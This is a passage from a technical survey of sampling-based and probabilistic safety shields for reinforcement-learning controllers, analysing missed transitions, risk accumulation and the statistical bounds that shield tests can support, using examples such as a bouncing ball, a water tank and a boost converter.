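Suppose an action has a dangerous outcome with probability p. One simulation misses it with probability 1 − p, so N independent simulations all miss it with probability

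(1 − p)ᴺ.

With m = 20, a single supporting point gives N = 20. A two-dimensional cell with three points per dimension has nine points, which gives N = 180.

| Probability of the outcome | Chance of missing it, N = 20 | Chance of missing it, N = 180 | Simulations needed for a 1% chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.01% | 90 |
| 1% | 82% | 16% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 84% | 4,603 |

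The column for 180 simulations assumes that the outcome has the same probability from all nine points. If it can occur from only one corner of the cell, the column for 20 applies. (Where the points lie can also cause misses, even in a system without randomness.)

A shield has many cells, so even a modest chance of missing a dangerous outcome in each cell leads to many errors. If 1,000 cells each have a dangerous outcome with a probability of 1%, running 180 simulations per cell will miss that outcome in about 164 cells. Running the synthesis twice with different random seeds can also produce different shields.

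Brorholt and colleagues chose m = 20 for the boost converter and the random walk, whose outcomes vary widely, and m = 1 for the ball, whose outcomes vary little. They give no formula for choosing m. They ran 10,000 tests of each shield and found no unsafe runs.

Even for the ball, m = 1 leaves many outcomes untried. A ball that lands at 10 m/s rebounds at 8.5 to 9.7 m/s, which covers 60 velocity intervals of width 0.02. Nine simulations can reach at most nine of these intervals. On average, the slowest of nine rebounds is 0.12 m/s faster than the worst case of 8.5 m/s, a difference of about 1 joule of energy per kilogram.

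The margin from coarse cells probably compensates for the bounces the simulations missed. At 5 m/s, each shift within a cell can remove up to 0.3 joules per kilogram from the ball, so a few shifts remove more energy than the missed bounces would. On a finer grid, the same m might not be enough.

### Noise without a largest value

Engineers often model disturbances with a Gaussian distribution, which gives every value a positive density. If each variable of a system receives Gaussian noise, any action can take the system from any cell to any other. A single unsafe cell therefore makes every action unsafe in every cell. The algorithm removes all the cells in its first pass, and the exact game has no shield.

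Coshy can still produce a shield when disturbances have unbounded range, which Brorholt and colleagues mention as a side effect of drawing outcomes at random. But such a shield exists only because the simulations never drew a sufficiently extreme value.

Suppose an action's target is a point three standard deviations from the edge of an unsafe region. The action then has a 0.135% chance of ending in that region. With 20 simulations, there is a 97% chance that none of them ends there, so the shield will probably allow the action. With 180 simulations, that chance falls to 78%. With 10,000, it is about one in a million, so the shield will almost certainly forbid the action.

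The number of simulations therefore acts as an unstated safety threshold. The largest of 20 Gaussian values has a median of 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, which rises to 2.7 for 180 values and 4.8 for a million. The shield treats the noise roughly as if it ended there. When disturbances are bounded, adding simulations brings the shield closer to the exact one for those supporting points, but with Gaussian noise it makes the shield stricter until eventually the shield allows nothing.

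The formula for missed outcomes also gives an upper limit on the average accepted risk. Using an action leads to danger only if the simulations missed its dangerous outcome and that outcome then occurs. The probability of both is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is largest when p = 1/(N + 1). The maximum is 1.8% per use for N = 20 and 0.2% for N = 180. These figures are averages over many possible syntheses. If the simulations for a particular shield missed the outcome, the risk is the full p each time the action is used.

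A modeller can make the limit explicit by truncating the distribution. If the model excludes disturbances beyond four standard deviations, the exact game may have a shield again. Real Gaussian disturbances exceed this limit with a probability of about 0.006% per step, so the chance that at least one will exceed it over 1,200 steps is about 7%.

### Small risks that add up

Another way to state the limit is to let the shield allow any action whose risk stays below a chosen number. If the number applies to each step separately, the risk accumulates. The ball's player makes 1,200 decisions in two minutes. Suppose the shield accepts a risk of 0.001 per decision, and the agent always takes all of it. The chance of a safe run is then

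0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30.

To keep 99% of such runs safe, the shield could accept a risk of only about 0.000008 per decision.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build shields for systems that may estimate their own state incorrectly. They start with a set of states within which some policy can keep the system for N steps with probability at least ε. The shield allows an action if the system will stay in the set at the next step with probability at least γ. The bound ε applies to a well-chosen policy, and an agent that chooses freely among the allowed actions may do worse. With γ = 0.99, its chance of staying in the set for 100 steps could be as low as 37%.

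Extending a shield's lookahead helps only if the new horizon is long enough. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that allows an action if the agent can still avoid an accident over the next h steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose probability is within one percentage point of the highest. It recalculates these probabilities in each state, without counting the risks the agent has already taken.

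In one test, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, both 100 steps long. With h = 75 or less, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of runs were unsafe. With h = 100 or more, it took the safe road and had no accidents. In another test, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. Raising h from 6 to 200 reduced the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

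### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A safety threshold can instead limit the risk over the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies such thresholds for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and known probabilities. It first examines an earlier design, the δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest one available.

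In their example, an agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can take a risky action with a 10% chance of an accident or a safe action with none. The third state always carries a 10% risk. The lowest possible total risk is therefore 10%, and taking one risky action raises it to 19%. A δ-shield that accepts up to twice the lowest risk allows the risky action in the first state. It makes the same comparison in the second state and allows the risky action there too. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 27.1%. With ten such choices, the total could reach 69%.

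An ideal shield would make every agent safe and never interfere with agents that are already safe. For a threshold of zero, the most permissive shield from an exact safety game does both. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system for which no shield can do both.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a harmless action and a harmful one that always causes an accident. An agent that chooses the harmful action in only one of the rooms has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, so the shield must allow that action in either room. But then it also allows an agent to choose the harmful action in both rooms and always have an accident. The shield observes only one room in each run, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other.

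### Keeping track of risk

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of the ideal. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever the current run did not go. At each decision, it calculates

(probability of reaching this point) × (lowest achievable risk after the choice − lowest achievable risk before it)

and adds the result to a running total. Once a choice would push the total above the threshold minus the lowest risk achievable from the start, the shield permits only the safest actions. In the example, the harmful action in either room adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which just fits the budget. The shield therefore allows the harmful action in both rooms. It never blocks a safe agent, but it can allow an unsafe one.

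The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything the current run did not show. It allows a risky action only after the agent has given up enough other risks. In the example, it blocks the harmful action in both rooms, so the actual risk is 0 even though 0.5 would be acceptable.

Between these two are "saturated" shields. They are safe, and they cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. One such shield allows the harmful action only in room 1, and another only in room 2. A third allows the agent to choose it with a probability of up to 30% in room 1 and up to 70% in room 2, for a total risk of at most 0.5. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist but have no general algorithm that computes one outright. They approach one step by step:

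1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice from a log of the agent's behaviour, together with the history that led to it.
3. Calculate the highest risk any agent could reach if the shield allowed this choice too.
4. Keep the change only if that risk is within the threshold, then go on to the next choice.

The order in which choices are considered matters, because accepting a useless one early can use up the budget for a better one later. The method can also run while the agent is learning, but the shield may change only between runs. If it changed during a run in the example, it would accept the harmful action in whichever room the agent had just entered, and every run would end in an accident.

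The table shows how the shields performed on a simulated drone delivery task with 1,859 states and a threshold of 0.2. The agent had learned to maximise its reward without regard to safety.

| Shield | Risk of an accident | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0.000 | 21% |
| δ-shield (additive version) | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |
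| Built while running | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 0.054 | 24% |

The δ-shield had no effect here, while the shield built from a log used the whole risk budget without exceeding it. Ignoring the history usually made the shield stricter, but not always. On a power-management task with a randomly acting agent and a threshold of 0.05, the shield that ignored the history allowed 99% of actions, while the one that used it allowed 84%. A shield that ignores the history can apply what it has accepted in one run to every later run that reaches the same state.

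This matters for hybrid systems because, even on a grid of cells, two runs of the ball with 1,200 random decisions would almost never share a history for long. A shield that relied on full histories would soon have no matching history and allow only the safest actions.

### Finite models with ranges of probabilities

The shields of Heck and colleagues need exact probabilities for a finite model. Dividing a continuous system into cells does not provide them, because the probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system starts.

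Suppose a tank overflows at a level of 2, and an action raises the level by a random amount between 1 and 2, with every amount equally likely. The tank cannot overflow from a level of 0, but it overflows almost 50% of the time from just below 0.5. The probability of an overflow therefore ranges from 0 to 50% across the cell [0, 0.5), but only from 0 to 10% across the cell [0, 0.1). If the limit for this step is 20%, a cautious shield would forbid the action throughout the wider cell but allow it in the narrower one.

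A finite model of this kind is an imprecise Markov decision process, which has a set of possible probability distributions over the next cells for each cell and action. *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (Jaeger, Bacci and colleagues, 2020) uses such models to extend the upper and lower bounds on expected cost from *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*. If the model assigns a cost of 1 to the first entry into an unsafe state and 0 to everything else, the expected cost is the probability of an accident, so the same bounds apply to risk.

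To compute the upper bound, the algorithm starts with a cost of zero for every cell and repeatedly updates it. For each action, it adds the immediate cost to the average cost of the next cells under the least favourable distribution. The cell's new cost is the lowest result among its actions. The lower bound uses the most favourable distribution instead. Jaeger and colleagues prove that splitting cells never makes the bounds worse.

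The 2019 convergence theorem applied only to processes that end within N steps. The 2020 version also covers the first N steps of a process that continues. If probabilities and costs vary continuously with the state, the two bounds for those steps approach each other as the cells shrink. Jaeger and colleagues conjecture that the bounds also converge for the total cost of unlimited runs.

The continuity condition requires nearby starting states to have nearly the same distribution of outcomes, which excludes many hybrid systems. If the action in the tank example raised the level by exactly 1.5, the tank would always overflow from starting levels of 0.5 or more and never from lower ones. Any cell with 0.5 in its interior, however narrow, would then have overflow probabilities ranging from 0 to 100%. The ball in free flight has the same problem because its motion has no randomness, so the probabilities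 add little to what the safety game already contains.

For the random walk, whose outcomes vary continuously, Jaeger and colleagues tried cells of width 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, and the bounds tightened each time. They also used the bounds to check the costs that UPPAAL Stratego had learned. Some fell outside the bounds, so they had to be wrong. The learned strategy disagreed with the bounds mostly in places the walk rarely reaches from its starting point, where the learner had little data.

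Computing the bounds requires a full mathematical model and a practical way to find the least favourable distribution for each cell and action. Coshy needs only a simulator, which provides neither. Ranges estimated from observed frequencies are a partial substitute. Brorholt and colleagues (2026) estimate them for finite systems whose possible moves are already known. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, the cautious version of their shield blocks the action, while the optimistic version allows it, which lets the agent collect more data about the action but risks an accident.

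## Unsafe transitions that sampling misses

Sampling can leave moves out of the safety game, but it cannot add false ones if the simulator is accurate. Each missing move takes an option away from the opponent, so the controller may seem able to win from cells where it would lose. A sampled shield therefore allows every action that the exact shield for the same grid allows, and may also allow some that the exact shield forbids.

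This follows because the test for a safe cell is easier to meet when some of an action's possible next cells are missing. In every pass, the sampled game keeps all the cells that the exact game keeps, and possibly others. With no simulations, the game would have no moves, and the shield would allow every action in every cell that contains no unsafe state.

A negative result from sampling is therefore more reliable than a positive one. If the sampled game has no way to keep the system safe from some cell, neither does the exact game. If the sampled game does yield a shield, the shield may exist only because of missing moves. Adding supporting points can only make a shield stricter, provided the old points stay where they are. (Going from three evenly spaced points per dimension to four shifts the middle ones, so a few recorded moves can disappear.)

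### The tank with one point per cell

The tank from the earlier example must keep its level in the range [0, 4). Filling raises the level by 2.5 and draining lowers it by 1.5. With cells of width 1 and two supporting points per cell, the algorithm correctly found that the grid was too coarse for a shield. With a single point at the lower end of each cell, it records these moves:

| Cell | Fill leads to | Drain leads to |
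|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | [2, 3) | outside |
| [1, 2) | [3, 4) | outside |
| [2, 3) | outside | [0, 1) |
| [3, 4) | outside | [1, 2) |

Every cell now has an action that seems safe, so the first pass removes nothing. The shield allows only filling below 2 and only draining from 2 up. Starting from an empty tank, it produces the levels

0 → 2.5 → 1 → 3.5 → 2 → 0.5 → 3 → 1.5 → 4,

and the tank overflows at the eighth action.

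The shield wrongly allows filling at levels from 1.5 up to 2, where it causes an overflow. The only simulation of filling from the cell containing these levels started at 1 and ended safely at 3.5. No agent can avoid the accident, because the shield leaves it no choice of action in any cell. The changes in level from filling and draining differ by exactly 4, the width of the safe range, so the tank passes through the range's eight half-unit intervals in a fixed order. From any safe starting level, it reaches the dangerous interval after at most seven actions.

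### Where simulations miss moves

Sampling can miss a transition even when the motion is smooth. In the bouncing ball example, one cell of width 0.02 contains the states where the ball is at a height of 5.00 to 5.02 metres and rising at 2.08 to 2.10 m/s. With n = 2, UPPAAL Coshy places its supporting points at the four corners of this cell. If the player does not hit the ball, the four simulations end in four different cells. But a ball that starts at 5.00 metres and 2.085 m/s ends in a fifth cell, at 5.159 metres and 1.104 m/s, as do about 1% of the starting states in the cell. The simulations miss the fifth cell because the region of possible end states only just overlaps it, and none of the region's corners lies inside it. With n = 3, the simulation from one of the additional points ends in the fifth cell.

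Thresholds that switch a system's behaviour make unsafe transitions harder to find by sampling. Hitting the ball works only when it is at least 4 metres high. Suppose a cell covers heights from 3.9 to 4.2 metres and n is 2. The hit does nothing at the lower supporting points and works at the upper ones, just below 4.2 metres. For a given velocity, a successful hit leaves the ball with the least energy at exactly 4 metres, where there is no supporting point. A ball hit there has about 2 joules per kilogram less energy than the one simulated from just below 4.2 metres. In smooth motion, the worst outcome often starts at a corner of the cell, but a threshold can move that starting point into the interior.

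Cells of width 0.02 or 0.01 avoid this problem for the ball because a cell boundary falls at exactly 4 metres. The grid of energies and velocities lacks this advantage because the 4-metre limit is a curve in those coordinates and cuts through the cells.

Bounces near the end of a control period cause a similar split. A ball falling at 9.5 m/s falls almost 1 metre in 0.1 seconds. If it starts slightly below 1 metre, it bounces just before the next decision and is rising when the decision is made, but if it starts slightly above 1 metre, it is still falling. Sometimes the ball bounces before the decision only if it starts in one corner of a cell. If no supporting point lies near that corner, the record contains no bounce. If one does, the simulations from that point alone have to represent every possible rebound, which adds to the risk of missing rare outcomes.

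Simulated paths can miss a narrow obstacle that lies between them. Suppose a robot, small enough to treat as a point, starts in a cell 20 cm wide and drives straight ahead for one control period towards a post 6 cm wide. If the simulated starting points are evenly spaced from edge to edge of the cell, two, three or four of them can all miss the post, since even four are about 6.7 cm apart. Five points are 5 cm apart, so at least one path must hit it. This calculation requires knowing the width of the narrowest obstacle, which a user who has only a simulator may not know.

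The ball's unsafe set in the 2023 model is also thin, reaching only a centimetre above the ground. A ball that leaves the ground at 1 m/s spends about a tenth of its flight in this set, so it will probably be outside the set at any single decision. For the ball, this only delays detection, because a ball this slow can no longer be saved.

Other systems can also become unsafe and recover before the next decision. The satellite from the coordinate-change experiments can travel up to 0.1 units between decisions, so it could cut about 0.004 units into a disc of radius 0.3 while its positions at both decisions lie outside the disc. More supporting points would not help, because the exact game misses this too. The model has to record the crash, for example with a location like the ball's Stop.

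Brorholt observed that the ball can pass through a cell marked unsafe between decisions and still keep bouncing indefinitely. The mark means only that the controller may be unable to prevent an accident if it has to make its next decision in that cell.

### Errors in the simulator

All of this assumes that each simulation ends in the right place, which is difficult to ensure when the simulator has to find the exact moment of an event. At 10 m/s, a ball moves 1 cm, half the width of a cell, in a millisecond. If a simulator advances in one-millisecond steps, detects the impact at the end of a step, and puts the ball back on the ground at its current speed, the ball can gain up to 0.1 joules of energy per kilogram before it rebounds. With 10-millisecond steps, the gain can reach 1 joule per kilogram. The record would then include moves the real ball cannot make and omit some that it can.

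Sampling is especially likely to miss a threshold that is only just crossed. Suppose a rising ball in a model triggers a switch at a height of 5 metres. If the ball peaks a tenth of a millimetre above that height, it stays above it for 9 milliseconds. A simulator that checks the height every 10 milliseconds may find the ball below 5 metres at two consecutive checks and never trigger the switch.

Brorholt avoided both problems for the ball by calculating the moment of impact from a formula. He checked the program by confirming that it produced the same curve with several intervals between decisions, the shortest a thousandth of a second. Brorholt and colleagues describe Coshy as relying on UPPAAL's built-in simulator. Testing the finished shield with the same simulator would not reveal an error in the simulator, since the tests would contain it too.

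### How a missing move spreads

Most missing moves do no harm. Suppose the simulations miss a move from cell C to cell D under action a. If D is in fact safe, the omission doesn't make the shield less safe. If a has another recorded move from C to an unsafe cell, the shield already forbids a in C. The omission matters only when D is unsafe and every recorded move from C under a leads to a cell that seems safe.

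In that case the shield wrongly allows a in C. If C has another action that really is safe, the computation still correctly counts C as safe, and the error doesn't spread to other cells. But an agent can still choose a in C, and has reason to do so often if a better serves its objective. If a is the only action that seems safe, the computation wrongly counts C as safe. It then allows actions in other cells that lead to C, and may wrongly count those cells as safe too, so the error can spread backwards through the grid.

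The under-sampled tank shows how several missing moves combine. The exact game on the grid of width 1 has 13 moves, and the simulations found eight. These are the other five:

| Missing move | Levels from which it happens |
|---|---|
| Fill from [0, 1) to [3, 4) | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fill from [1, 2) to outside | 1.5 to 2 |
| Drain from [1, 2) to [0, 1) | 1.5 to 2 |
| Drain from [2, 3) to [1, 2) | 2.5 to 3 |
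| Drain from [3, 4) to [2, 3) | 3.5 to 4 |

Suppose one more simulation finds the overflow from [1, 2). The first pass removes that cell, and the second removes [3, 4) because draining from there can lead to [1, 2). The other two cells remain, with filling allowed in [0, 1) and draining in [2, 3). This shield is still wrong because, from an empty tank, it allows filling to 2.5 and then draining to 1, where it allows no action.

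If another simulation also finds that draining can lead from [2, 3) to [1, 2), the second pass removes [2, 3) as well, and the third removes [0, 1). Two extra moves are enough to reduce four safe cells to none. Adding only the move from [2, 3) to [1, 2) would have changed nothing, because [1, 2) would still have seemed safe. The drain moves from [1, 2) to [0, 1) and from [3, 4) to [2, 3) do not affect this result.

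In the exact game for the oscillator in Brorholt and colleagues' work on coordinate changes, such a chain left no cell in the grid marked safe. If the simulations miss the transitions that start a chain, all the cells further back can stay marked safe.

The free-flight move that the simulations missed is probably harmless. They did reach the neighbouring cell at the same height, where the ball rises slightly more slowly. If the player can keep the slower ball bouncing, the slightly faster one should normally be safe too.

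### Accuracy on 100 million random states

Brorholt and colleagues measured how many of the ball's moves their simulations missed. For various cell widths and values of n, they recorded the moves their simulations produced. They then drew 100 million random states with heights from 0 to 15 metres and velocities from −15 to 15 m/s, applied a random action to each, and checked whether the record included the resulting move.

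With n = 3, it did so more than 99% of the time for all cell widths up to 1. Adding supporting points improved accuracy more than shrinking the cells did.

This is good evidence that a few points capture most of the ball's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because the measure weights every state equally. With cells of width 0.02, the tested range contains 1,125,000 cells, or 2,250,000 pairs of a cell and an action. At an error rate of 1%, the record could be completely wrong for 22,500 of these pairs. If a shield wrongly allowed the player not to hit the ball in 1,000 critical cells, and all the moves behind this error were missing, the accuracy would fall by only 0.04 percentage points.

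The critical cells are also a small minority, and a missing move elsewhere rarely changes the shield. The measure gives dangerous misses and these harmless ones equal weight. In the free-flight example, with n = 2 and cells of width 0.02, such a miss occurs in one velocity interval out of ten and affects about 1% of the states there. The record is therefore about 99.9% accurate when the player does not hit the ball and it stays in the air.

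High accuracy does not guarantee a usable shield either. The record is more than 99% accurate for cells of width 1, but Brorholt and colleagues report that no cells remain safe for the ball unless the grid is quite fine.

### More supporting points for the ball

A more direct test is to let an agent act under the shield. Brorholt and colleagues used an agent that chose actions at random, because a trained agent might rarely need correcting. The shield replaced the random agent's unsafe choices in up to a million runs.

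| Cell width | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | unsafe run found | none found | none found | none found |
| 0.01 | none found | none found | none found | none found |

With n = 2 sample points per dimension on the coarser grid, the shield let the ball die. Brorholt and colleagues do not identify which missed transition caused this. Increasing n to 4 fixed the problem and took little longer to run. They did not test n = 3 on this grid, so the smallest sufficient number is unknown.

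Halving the cell width also removed the observed failures, even with n = 2. However, it moved the supporting points closer together too, so this result does not show that smaller cells are safer in themselves.

The sampled shield can also be compared with the provably safe shield from JuliaReach. JuliaReach computes a set of moves that includes every real one, so its safe cells are a subset of the exact game's, which are a subset of the sampled game's. For cells of width 0.01, the JuliaReach shield was slightly more cautious than the sampled one, but the two largely agreed. The exact shield lies between them, so the sampled shield cannot be far from it on that grid.

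For cells of width 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that any shield exists, although the sampled shields with n = 4 and above passed their tests. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that JuliaReach may have been too conservative. Another possibility is that the exact game on that grid has no shield, and the sampled ones exist only because sampling missed some transitions. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

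### A converter shield that disappeared with more points

The boost converter gave a stranger result. Brorholt and colleagues computed its shield for three cell widths.

| Cell width | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | shield, no unsafe run found | initial state unsafe | initial state unsafe |
| 0.02 | shield, no unsafe run found | shield, no unsafe run found | shield, no unsafe run found |
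| 0.01 | shield, no unsafe run found | shield, no unsafe run found | shield, no unsafe run found |

At width 0.05, the smallest number of points, n = 2, gave a shield that passed its tests, while larger numbers gave no shield for the initial state. If the simulator is sound, every recorded move is real, so the result for n = 3 means that the initial state is also unsafe in the exact game on this grid. The shield for n = 2 exists only because the simulations missed some moves.

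It could still work in practice because the game on such a coarse grid contains paths that the circuit never follows. Sampling more points found enough moves to complete such a path from the initial state to an unsafe one. Sampling only two points missed some of those moves, which happened to offset the overly conservative grid. The finer grids support this explanation, since they have shields for every n tested.

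The under-sampled tank has the same symptom. At width 1, one point gives a shield and two points give none, although a grid of width 0.5 shows that the tank is controllable. The tank's faulty shield causes an overflow from every starting level, but tests of the converter's shield found no accident. So if a shield disappears as n grows, it depended on missing moves, but those moves were not necessarily dangerous. The tests suggest that the converter's missing moves were mostly harmless, though they could have failed to find a rare accident. A cautious user would discard the shield for width 0.05 and use the grid of width 0.02, where all three values of n give a shield.

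### Two reasons to expect robustness

Brorholt and colleagues give two reasons why their sampled shields worked in practice: simulation can make the record of moves accurate, and the game is defined over cells rather than single states, which often makes it robust against small errors in that record. Brorholt had already suggested the second reason in the 2022 thesis. He found that sampling 256 points per cell made the shield stricter in a few places than sampling 16, and worried about "gaps" that could let an accident happen, but hoped the grid was conservative enough to make up for them.

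The results for the ball support the first reason, since accuracy is high with few points and the shield changes little when more are added. In principle, if a whole patch of starting states leads to a cell, sampling points close enough together will reveal the move. It is hard to know how close is enough, because the required spacing depends on the size of the smallest dangerous patch, and the simulations don't establish a lower limit on that size. A spacing that takes little computation for the ball may also take too much for a system with six variables.

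The second reason depends on which kind of move is missing. In the ball's free flight, the cell the simulations missed lies next to cells they found, and neighbouring cells usually have the same verdict. The opponent can also shift the ball within its cell at the next step, which often does more harm than the small difference between the missed end state and a recorded one. This protection weakens at the edge of the safe set, where neighbouring cells have different verdicts. The tank's missing overflow lies just beyond the recorded cell [3, 4), and the coarse grid does not prevent the accident.

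The protection also fails when the missed transition follows a different branch of the system's behaviour from the sampled runs. A ball's velocity can differ by almost 20 m/s depending on whether it bounces before the next decision, and a robot that hits a post enters a crash location instead of driving on. Shifting a recorded end state by one cell width cannot reproduce either difference, so at least one simulation has to take the dangerous branch, however coarse the cells are.

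## What statistical tests of a shielded system show

If no simulation took the dangerous branch during synthesis, the last chance to catch the error before deployment is to run the finished shield and look for accidents. Any accident proves that the shield has a fault, at least in the model. If none occur, the test gives only a statistical upper bound on how often accidents happen under the test conditions.

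### From clean runs to a bound

The tester chooses an agent, starts the system in a random initial state, lets the agent act under the shield for a fixed time, and notes whether the system became unsafe. The tester does this N times, with new random numbers each time. If each run has the same unknown probability p of becoming unsafe, the probability that all N runs stay safe is (1 − p)ᴺ.

A large p makes a long series of clean runs implausible. A two-sided 99% confidence interval allows an error of 0.5% at each end, so it excludes every p for which N clean runs would have a probability below 0.005. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.005, which gives

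p = 1 − 0.005^(1/N) ≈ 5.3/N.

If 10,000 runs produce no accidents, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an accident in a run is 0 to 0.00053. After a million runs without an accident, it is 0 to 0.0000053. According to UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, the tool uses this method for all probability estimates.

The 99% applies to the testing method, not to the particular shield. If many testers ran such tests, at most 1% of their intervals would miss the true probability, but no tester could tell from the result alone whether their interval was one of those.

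A single accident in a million runs would raise the upper end of the confidence interval only from 0.0000053 to 0.0000074, but it would also show that the shield has a fault. Brorholt and colleagues report only that they found an unsafe run for the bouncing ball's shield with n = 2 and cells of width 0.02. Without a count or an interval, a reader cannot tell whether that shield fails once in a million runs or once in ten.

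### Checking the published figures

Two published bounds do not match the formula. According to a table caption in the extended version of the 2025 Coshy paper, all the shields were at least 99.47% safe with 99% confidence. But Brorholt and colleagues ran 10,000 tests of each shield and found no unsafe run, for which the formula gives 99.947%. Their query result for the ball, an accident probability between 0 and 0.00053, agrees with the higher figure. The caption may be missing a 9, although 1,000 tests with no unsafe run would also give 99.47%.

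The other discrepancy makes a shield look safer than the test can show. In the preprint of the 2023 paper, the table for the ball gives an interval of 99.9999% to 100%, while the table for the other models gives 99.9995% to 100%. The stated test is a million runs in both cases, and a million runs without an accident give a lower bound of 99.9995%. A lower bound of 99.9999% at the same confidence level would require about 5.3 million such runs. A million give only about 63% confidence that the accident probability is below one in a million.

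The two 2023 tables contain 20 shields that passed the test. Each upper bound has at most a 0.5% chance of being too low, but the chance that at least one of the 20 is too low could be about 10%. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing the permitted error among the intervals. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 99% confidence, each interval can have only a 0.05% chance of being wrong. The bound after a million clean runs then rises only from 0.0000053 to 0.0000083.

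### Sound and unsound intervals

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) defines a method as sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the confidence level requires, whatever the true value is. The usual textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, does not meet this requirement. If no run violates safety, even in a sample of only ten, the estimated probability of a violation and its standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero.

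The Okamoto bound is sound but looser than necessary. It limits the error of an estimate from N runs to √(ln(2/δ)/2N), where δ is the permitted chance of exceeding that limit, whatever the outcomes of the runs. For 10,000 runs without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.016 on the failure probability at 99% confidence, about 30 times the Clopper–Pearson value. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, it requires 738 runs, the number used in the 2012 experiment with a ball thrown against a wall.

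UPPAAL's confidence intervals for probabilities are sound if the user fixes the number of runs in advance, as Brorholt and colleagues did. If the user doesn't set the number, UPPAAL recalculates the interval as runs finish and stops when it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues classify this procedure as unsound, even though each interval is a Clopper–Pearson interval. The interval's width depends on the results so far, so unrepresentative early results can end the test before later runs correct them. In their survey, five of eight tools used a sound method by default when the number of runs was fixed, but only two of ten did when it depended on the results.

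Stopping early also gives a weak bound. With UPPAAL's default settings, a test without accidents can end after 72 runs, which shows only that the accident probability is below about 5%. A tester who wants a stronger result has to request more runs or a narrower interval.

Estimating the average penalty is a poor substitute for counting accidents. Budde and colleagues give an example in which the average is dominated by an outcome with a probability of 1/1,000. With 500 runs per test, the textbook 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because about 61% of such tests never include the rare outcome. Rare dead balls, at 1,000 points each, could similarly mislead a tester who looked only at the ball's average penalty.

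### What the interval covers

The bound applies to one run length, one distribution of starting states, one model and one policy. Changing any of them can invalidate it.

The under-sampled tank from the previous section shows why run length matters. Starting from empty, it always overflows at the eighth action. If every test run started from empty and lasted seven actions, a million runs would produce no accidents, and the upper bound on the accident probability would be 0.0000053. If the runs lasted eight actions, every one would end in an accident.

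In the test runs, the ball starts at rest at a random height between 7 and 10 metres. Only a tenth of the runs start between 7 and 7.3 metres. If a user always drops the ball from that range, the accident probability could be ten times the average, so the bound after a million clean runs rises to 0.000053. The test gives no bound for a ball dropped from 5 metres.

No number of runs will reveal an error in the simulator or the model. For example, the model might assume that a ball loses at most 15% of its speed in a bounce, when a real ball can lose 20%.

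Even when all these conditions match, a small probability per run can become a large one in continuous use. A year contains 262,800 periods of 120 seconds. If each period counts as a separate run, the upper bounds translate as follows:

| Clean runs | Upper bound per run | Accidents per year at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0053 | 1,389 |
| 10,000 | 0.00053 | 139 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000053 | 1.4 |
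| 100,000,000 | 0.000000053 | 0.014 |

A system that passes a million runs without an accident could therefore still average 1.4 accidents a year, which would give it only about a 25% chance of going a year without one. The true average may well be zero, but the test cannot distinguish between the two. The conversion also assumes that every period starts the way a test run does, whereas a ball in continuous play starts each period in the state it was in when the last one ended.

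### Why a random agent, and what it misses

Brorholt and colleagues used a random agent for the million-run tests because a trained one might rarely choose actions that the shield would block. They tested trained agents on only 1,000 runs for each of ten training repetitions. Even if none of an agent's 1,000 runs is unsafe, the upper bound on its probability of an unsafe run is 0.53%.

A random agent makes many different choices, but it seldom makes the same kind of choice many times in a row. If an accident happens only when the agent picks the worse of two permitted actions at 20 successive decisions, a random agent causes it about once in a million attempts. With one attempt per run, there is a 39% chance that a million runs would all finish without an accident, even though an agent that always prefers the worse action would have one in every run.

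If the shield leaves a choice between two actions at no more than d decisions per run, another policy's accident probability is at most 2ᵈ times the random agent's, because the random agent makes the same choices as that policy with a probability of at least 1/2ᵈ. After a million runs of the random agent without an accident, the bound is 0.5% for d = 10. From d = 18 on, it exceeds 100% and is useless. The ball's player makes 1,200 decisions per run, and although many of them have no effect because the ball is out of reach, far more than 18 do.

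For the ball, a trained agent may even be a harder test than a random one. Every successful hit adds energy, so an agent that hits at random tends to keep the ball away from the low-energy states in which the shield has to intervene, while one that has learned to save hits lets the energy fall. The random agent is still a useful test, since it exposed the fault in the shield with n = 2. The ball's 10,000 clean runs in the 2025 paper by Brorholt and colleagues came from a trained agent, but that agent was trained to save hits, not to cause accidents, so another permitted policy could still be more dangerous.

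### Searching for the most dangerous policy

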